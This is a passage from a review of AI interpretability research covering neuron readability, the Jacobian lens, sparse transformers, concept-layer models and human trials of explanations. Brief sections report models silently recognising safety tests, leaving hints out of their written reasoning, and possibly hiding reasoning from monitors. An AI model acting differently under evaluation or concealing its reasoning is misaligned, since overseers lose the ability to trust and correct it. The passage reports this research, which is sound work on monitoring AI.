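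In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly that an account of a large model short enough for a person to follow would leave out most of what the model does. They compare large models to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few parts. They also think years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little of practical use, and they would rather study patterns of activity spread across the whole network, which is closer to what a probe does.

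Like Rudin's argument about post hoc explanations, this objection has little force against answers to narrow questions. For example, "the model's answer passes through Texas" is a short statement that held up in an experiment. The method yields such statements for only some prompts, which is a more serious problem than the size of the model.

### The case for going back to neurons

Dictionaries are only necessary if the neurons themselves are no use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". They looked for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the choice between the singular and the plural verb. To test a set, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values and calculated

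faithfulness = (m(set) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average value. Suppose m is 4 in the whole model, 1 with nothing intact, and 3.7 with only the set intact. Faithfulness is then (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the neurons in the set to their average values, which should destroy the preference.

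A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, making it as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders because they measured the MLPs after their final mixing step, which made circuits about 100 times larger than measuring the neurons before it, and because they used integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a method that holds attention and some other steps fixed. This method needs one backward pass, compared with ten in their version of integrated gradients.

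They found the city-to-state-to-capital route in neurons as well, and could change the answer by altering small sets of them. This method needs no second network and has no reconstruction error to account for. But the figure of 200 counts the same neuron separately at each token, and the sentences follow only four templates. A small circuit also isn't automatically readable, because someone still has to work out what each neuron means.

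In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata claims that this is usually possible. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped spread the idea he now rejects. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation.

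He explains most other cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activity. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

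*I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, warns that the 90% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models and standards differ. The 2023 study counted a neuron only if a short explanation predicted most of its variation, while Cammarata counts neurons with one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in 2023, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70%. The sampling error is only about 4 points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning.

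Nanda thinks the essay's definition is too loose, and still sees several meanings in some of its examples. The worry is fair because a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any set of texts. Cammarata has cases where the theme passed a check. One neuron responded to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali, and when he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". The same test on a random sample, scored on texts that the explanation's writer hadn't seen, would be far more convincing than a list of cases.

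Nanda's other objection is that neurons act in combination. Knowing that one neuron detects pointed shapes doesn't reveal what it contributes when a hundred others are active. Coverage is also still a problem at 90%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the unexplained 2 to 4% would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles, and nobody can know in advance that these are unimportant.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9%. The share fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, and that number determines how much there is to read. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in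 the residual stream, which has much more need to compress information, but not in the MLP neurons, where overlapping features would interfere too much. If she is right, those who report readable neurons and those who report compressed features may be describing different parts of the same model.

### Words the model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026 in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series, looks only for internal activity that corresponds to words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which tokens the activity at a given layer tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text:

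lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the residual stream at that layer. The matrix J describes how small changes in h affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and W is the model's own matrix for turning final-layer activity into a score for each token. Norm rescales its input, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is meant to pick out what the activity generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in one prompt.

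In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In another experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component with the "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby".

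The researchers also split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5% of trials.

This makes the lens attractive to an auditor. It needs no dictionary of features, and its output is a short list of words. In safety tests, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when nothing in the model's output suggested that the model had recognised a test. Suppressing the internal activity behind those words could bring out hidden harmful behaviour.

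A concept's absence from the lens is harder to interpret. The lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked when the events took place. A concept's absence from the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model isn't using it.

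### The model's own written reasoning

The easiest explanation to get from a language model is the one it writes itself, but this may not describe how it reached its answer. In Anthropic's 2025 tracing work, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using parallel routes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method people learn at school but not the one the attribution graph showed.

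Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so this text can be part of the computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it is a complete account of how the model reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a complete account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

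A model can easily use a hint like that without writing anything down, which makes it a severe test. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in the same year that written reasoning is much more informative when the task is too hard to do without it, and found that models then struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. A reviewer can check whether a model depends on its written reasoning by changing or deleting a step and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the text says, the model didn't use the text to reach it.

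It is uncertain how long this will remain useful. Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that AI agents may now be able to hide their visible reasoning. An auditor who relies on written reasoning should repeat the hint tests on every new version of a model, because a good result for the previous version may no longer hold.

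## Training language models to be readable

Developers can train a language model to be easier to read, rather than train it as usual and then try to read whatever structure results. OpenAI has tried removing almost all of a small model's connections so that people can trace a computation from start to finish. Guide Labs has added a layer of concepts just before the output of a much larger model, similar to the concept bottlenecks used in image models.

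### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each MLP neuron reads every number in the residual stream and adds to every number in it. If the stream has 2,048 numbers, a single neuron has 4,096 connections to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places.

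Training repeats two steps:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

The share of weights kept in the second step shrinks during the first half of training and then stays constant, at about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

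Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still does the job, by minimising

task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. The search freezes every deleted node at its average activity. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a typical probability of about 86%.

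Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by its edges, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. In the reverse test, deleting only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not compensate for their loss.

### Closing a quotation mark

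One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it records where the quotation began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
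2. At the end of the quotation, an attention head finds the token where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

This circuit explains more than Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku do, because the first neuron shows why the head attends to the opening mark, and the circuit needs no error term.

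However, the explanation covers only one task. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its main parts have to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

### Predicting a failure on long lists

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A person would count the brackets still open, but the model calculates an average:

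1. A detector becomes active at each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's activity over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head becomes active only if the average is high enough, and makes the model write two closing brackets.

Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets written |
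|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short list within a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long list within a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and the model made them. Even the unpruned model failed on long lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of each node, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it. A developer who had tested the model only on short lists would have had no reason to expect these errors.

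The full bracket circuit is more complicated than these three steps. Its 6 main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without starting from the task. They only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set of items. It copies the variable's name to the place where its value was assigned and later searches for that name. They chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

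### Explaining one weight at a time

A weight that helps close quotation marks may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether one short description could capture when a weight matters across all of a model's training text. They set the weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for recognising those places.

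To score a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 10 units, restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 2, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves a rise of 9. The rule then accounts for 80% of the weight's effect and its opposite for 10%. To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% and its opposite for at most 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, which ruled out descriptions such as "always".

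| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, children's-style stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which share a design and training data. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably explained weights. The first column shows how easily a language model can find a rule that fits the examples it has seen. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is higher than the strict test supports.

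Most of the surviving weights in the sparse models therefore still have no reliable description. Results were better for the most important weights, about a quarter of which passed. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters. It might identify verbs of speech such as "shouted" without explaining what the weight contributes to the prediction.

### One hundred to one thousand times the computing

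Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding non-zero weights improves both, because there are more places to put the connections. Gao and colleagues have so far struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A later design by Drori, used for the two story models in the table, attaches a dense output layer to a sparse core. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this recovers some of the lost ability.

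Researchers can also use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activity between the two models before every attention step and every MLP. Training rewarded matching the dense model's predictions when some layers came from one model and the rest from the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

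These tests show that a named signal in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that both models use the same circuit. The models also had only four layers. Gao and colleagues suggest bridging a large model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, which would take less work than explaining everything the model does.

### A concept layer in an eight-billion-parameter model

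Guide Labs leaves most of the network opaque and uses a concept layer to make only the last step readable. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. It starts with a block of blank tokens and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing strictly from left to right. The concept layer also works in ordinary language models.

For each token, the opaque part of the network produces a list of numbers, h. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the formula by which the concept layer splits it into three parts:

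h = k + u + ε

- k is the contribution of about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". Each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, and the layer multiplies that list by the concept's current strength.
- u is the same for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, which the model develops during training.
- ε (epsilon) is the residual, which is whatever remains after subtracting k and u from h.

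At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active for any token. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible next token is the sum of contributions from the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual. If "stocks" gets a score of 6, for example, 3 might come from labelled concepts such as "Investing and Capital Markets", 2 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the residual. These contributions add up exactly to the score, and nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

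The labels come from a system called Atlas. It extracted topics from millions of documents, merged them into a fixed list, and trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not on which word. Training therefore compares the label with the probability that at least one token expresses the concept:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

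With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the label is present, training pushes this number towards 1.

A further loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts leave out, and another penalises overlap between the two groups. Training also drops the residual at random to reduce the model's reliance on it.

### What the concept layer costs

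To measure how much the concept layer worsens performance, Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion models with and without it. Ten times the computation lowered the best achievable loss by about 13% in ordinary models without the layer and 15% in those with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Guide Labs concludes that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed with scale.

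The results are evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, but the concept models' faster improvement is probably misleading. The concept list was the same size in every model, so it took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and only 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs acknowledges that this held back the smallest concept models, which makes the gains at larger sizes look bigger.

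The comparison also included no opaque model of Steerling-8B's size trained on the same data, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing as the largest model that was included. Any estimate of how much worse a concept model performs than an opaque one at 8 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that Guide Labs had predicted from smaller concept models.

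Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 57.8%, after training with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as within about 10% of these models. The average gap is about 6 percentage points, or about 11% of their average score, but it varies widely between models. Steerling-8B scored higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) but far lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

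These scores show that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much of the gap comes from the layer, because the models also differ in their data, design and computing power. Most of the other models' scores come from their developers, who may have used different test settings.

### How much passes through labelled concepts

Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the finished Steerling-8B. For each prediction, it calculates

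(|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

and then averages the results. In the "stocks" example, this is (3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.83. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, gives a similar figure of over 84%.

Both figures combine labelled and unlabelled concepts. The result would be 0.876 whether labelled concepts contributed 80% and unlabelled ones 7.6%, or the reverse. The figure therefore only sets an upper limit of 87.6% on the average share from labelled concepts, and the real share could be much lower.

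One of Guide Labs' experiments suggests that the unlabelled concepts matter. When the company compressed the lists of numbers for these concepts in a smaller model and left the labelled concepts' lists unchanged, concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. A drop of this size would be surprising if unlabelled concepts contributed almost nothing.

The formula can also exaggerate the role of concepts because it ignores signs. If labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, unlabelled concepts subtract 5, and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%. Yet the two groups of concepts cancel out, so the token's score is 1, the same as the residual.

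Guide Labs could answer the question by reporting the three shares separately, with their signs, and by testing how well the model predicts from labelled concepts alone. It has released the base model's weights, so other researchers can run these tests too.

### An exact sum above an opaque network

The contributions add up exactly because the residual contains whatever the other parts leave out, which would work for any choice of parts. In the finished model, k, u and ε sum to h, so the output layer receives the same numbers it would without the concept layer. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction would be just as exact if its error were added back.

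Steerling-8B has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because its training shaped h to fit the concepts, while a sparse autoencoder has to find its features in a model that was trained without them. The addition would be exact even if the concept names were meaningless, so how useful Steerling-8B's explanations are depends on how small the residual is and whether the names are right.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through labelled or unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs later tried removing the residual from a smaller model during training. Concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but the model predicted text much worse. It also scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. The company therefore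 kept the residual.

The announcement, by contrast, reports that removing the residual from the trained Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true, because a network may need the residual to learn well and depend on it less afterwards. But benchmark answers can stay the same when the model's probabilities change, so the small effect doesn't prove that the residual is unimportant.

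The concept names may also be inaccurate, because labelled concepts can leak in language models as they do in image models. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The calculated effect of that concept on the output would still be correct.

Guide Labs asked people to judge some of the names. In the first part, participants saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and judged the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. In the second part, they rated how well different names fitted such lists. Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for the better set of deliberately wrong names. These ratings are good evidence that Atlas usually chooses sensible names for groups of words. However, the lists came from the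 training text, so the study didn't test whether the concepts inside Steerling-8B have the same meanings.

To check the model itself, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A stricter check would be to retrain the model with random labels, as De Santis and colleagues did for image models. If the new model scored as well on concept contribution, that score would be weak evidence that people can understand the concepts.

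### Changing the output through a concept

A readable concept should also let people change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's list of numbers to the network's internal activity. The method worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, because the model had not encountered such changes during training.

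The company then trained the model to respond to them. A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2, both for expressing the concept and for quality. The combined score rose from 1.020 to 1.148, but the earlier version had already scored 1.156 with only the concept's name and description added to its prompt. These results give little reason to use the concept layer to introduce a topic, although it could still be useful for suppressing one, which is harder to do with a prompt.

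One of Steerling-8B's two other kinds of explanation measures the influence of each word in the prompt, using integrated gradients with the blank token as the baseline. The blank token is a better baseline than a list of zeros because the model was trained on blank tokens, although the points between the blank and the real word still fall outside its training data.

To indicate the influence of training data, it retrieves passages similar to the output. The announcement describes this as tracing the data that "drove the output", but the technical paper claims only similarity. The retrieved passages could help someone check for copied text, but they don't show what the model would have written if it had never seen them.

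### Tracing a route or naming the topics

For the earlier prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Steerling-8B might show that concepts for Texas and capital cities raised the score for "Austin". It couldn't show which steps the model took to reach the answer, because those steps happen in the opaque layers. A weight-sparse model could in principle show them, but OpenAI's sparse models were trained only on Python code and can't answer the question.

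A developer who wants to know whether a model follows a sound rule needs something like the bracket circuit, which shows how the rule works and when it fails. A company that wants a record of which topics influenced each answer could get one from Steerling-8B, provided it also records how much of the answer came from unlabelled concepts and the residual. The running cost is small, but Steerling-8B scores below several older open models of the same size.

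## Testing whether people decide better with the explanation

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help anyone. A loan officer may misread it, or ignore it because the prediction alone is quicker to use. It may also make the officer trust the model more, whether or not the model is right. "Late payments raised this applicant's risk" sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan, even if the bank recorded the payments as late by mistake. Faithfulness tests can't detect these problems, because they compare the explanation with the model and involve no users.

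### Four results to compare

A sound test assigns people to groups at random, gives every group the same cases, and compares the accuracy of

1. the person alone
2. the model alone
3. the person with the model's prediction
4. the person with the prediction and the explanation.

To measure what an explanation adds, a study must compare people who see only the model's prediction with people who see both the prediction and the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared these two groups and people deciding without AI, and found that predictions tended to help but explanations added no further benefit. Without the prediction-only group, the whole benefit would have appeared to come from the explanations.

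The second result shows whether the person contributes anything. In an image task in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people's average error was 10.0 when they worked alone and 8.4 when they saw the model's prediction, but the model's own error was 8.5. Adding explanations did not reduce people's error further. Sometimes people with help do worse than the model alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

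A study can also take each person through the stages in order. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reveals the prediction and the explanation separately within the same decision. This needs fewer participants, but people have had longer to think by the last stage, which could account for some of the change in their decisions.

The test also needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but states that all the advice in the study was correct. Anything that made people agree with the advice more often would therefore have looked helpful.

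### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Suppose a loan officer reviews the files of 100 past borrowers and has to say which defaulted. Working alone, the officer classifies 75 borrowers correctly, while the model classifies 80 correctly.

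| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Accepts wrong advice (20 cases) | 10 | 14 |
| Right decisions | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

The explanation makes the officer agree with the model in 90 cases instead of 82. It prevents four mistakes and causes four others, so accuracy stays the same. In general, for a yes-or-no decision,

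accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of advice that is correct, a is the share of correct advice the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong advice the person accepts. Here the explanation raises a from 90% to 95% and b from 50% to 70%.

If those rates stayed the same with a model that was right 95% of the time, the explanation would raise the officer's accuracy from 88% to almost 92%. With a model that was right 60% of the time, it would lower accuracy from 74% to 69%. The explanation doesn't help the officer spot errors with either model. Average accuracy can therefore rise just because the explanation makes people agree with the model more often, whether or not it is right. With the better model, the bank would do even better by following every prediction.

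### House prices and a fully visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions for typical apartments were the same in every group. The coefficients were a faithful explanation because they were the model itself.

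The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom saw no model. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Everybody would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

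In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing any model, then revised their estimates. Seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people made no initial estimates, and seeing the coefficients again made them worse at this. The effect essentially vanished when a message warned them that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The coefficients had probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

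These experiments tested one model on one task, and the findings on error detection came from a few unusual apartments. The results don't justify hiding a model's internals from its developers, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the cases the model would get wrong by reading its coefficients.

### Explanations when people and the model are equally good

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the model's prediction and confidence, which is a harder standard to beat than a prediction alone.

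On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model showed its confidence scores, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its prediction. That difference was not significant, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer example. But for book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to be wary.

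### Clinicians and a biased model

Both of those studies tested members of the public. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They also saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians were also shown heat maps explaining the predictions.

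| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan) reports that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the model.

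The estimated benefit of heat maps with a biased model was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point drop caused by the biased predictions. The study was an online survey, and radiologists might have read the heat maps better than the clinicians who took part.

### Trials and meta-analyses from 2025 and 2026

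*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. People with predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who saw predictions alone, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. On the beer reviews, where participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than half a percentage point.

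Even that estimate may be too high, because the benefit of explanations over predictions alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The average counts all correct decisions together, so it doesn't show in which kinds of cases explanations help or harm.

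Explanations written by language models have a similar problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they made people rely on predictions more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy didn't meaningfully change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found slightly better results, with explanations in ordinary language raising appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people agreed with the advice didn't measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

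An experiment with 200 people suggests why explanations can have opposing effects on decisions. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues counted how often participants gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. People who found the system more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But they also thought the system more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more such mistakes. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, so the evidence linking perceived transparency, these attitudes and the mistakes is correlational.

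### Where explanations helped

The clearest gains came from specialists who could compare the explanation with their own knowledge. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts doing real manufacturing work had a median error rate five times lower with explanations than with predictions alone.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain for 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy, which gave equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them worked under both conditions, so practice could also have affected the result unless the order varied.

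The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. A heat map shows where the network found its evidence, which tells a surgeon little if they already see the tumour. The dermatologists' explanations may have been more useful because they were designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning.

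### Were the experiments fair to explanations?

Many studies were too short for people to learn when to trust the model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Without feedback, a user can't learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

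Berger and colleagues compared each human–AI team with the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Teams that had explanations but no feedback did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams with both did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomised feedback, so other differences between them could be responsible. A team can also do well without the explanations helping. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams beat both the people and the model working alone, but did just as well without explanations.

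It is fair to object that lay participants' results on house prices may not generalise to medicine, but the trials with clinicians and neurosurgeons show that a lack of expertise can't explain all the disappointing results. A more persuasive objection is that the explanations weren't built for the decision. An attribution shows the loan officer what moved the prediction, but the officer needs to know whether the prediction is wrong. Many tests also leave out the knowledge that would make an explanation useful. Participants who see only the model's input columns can't recognise a clerical error and overrule the model, as the loan officer in the first section could.

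### Designs that make people check

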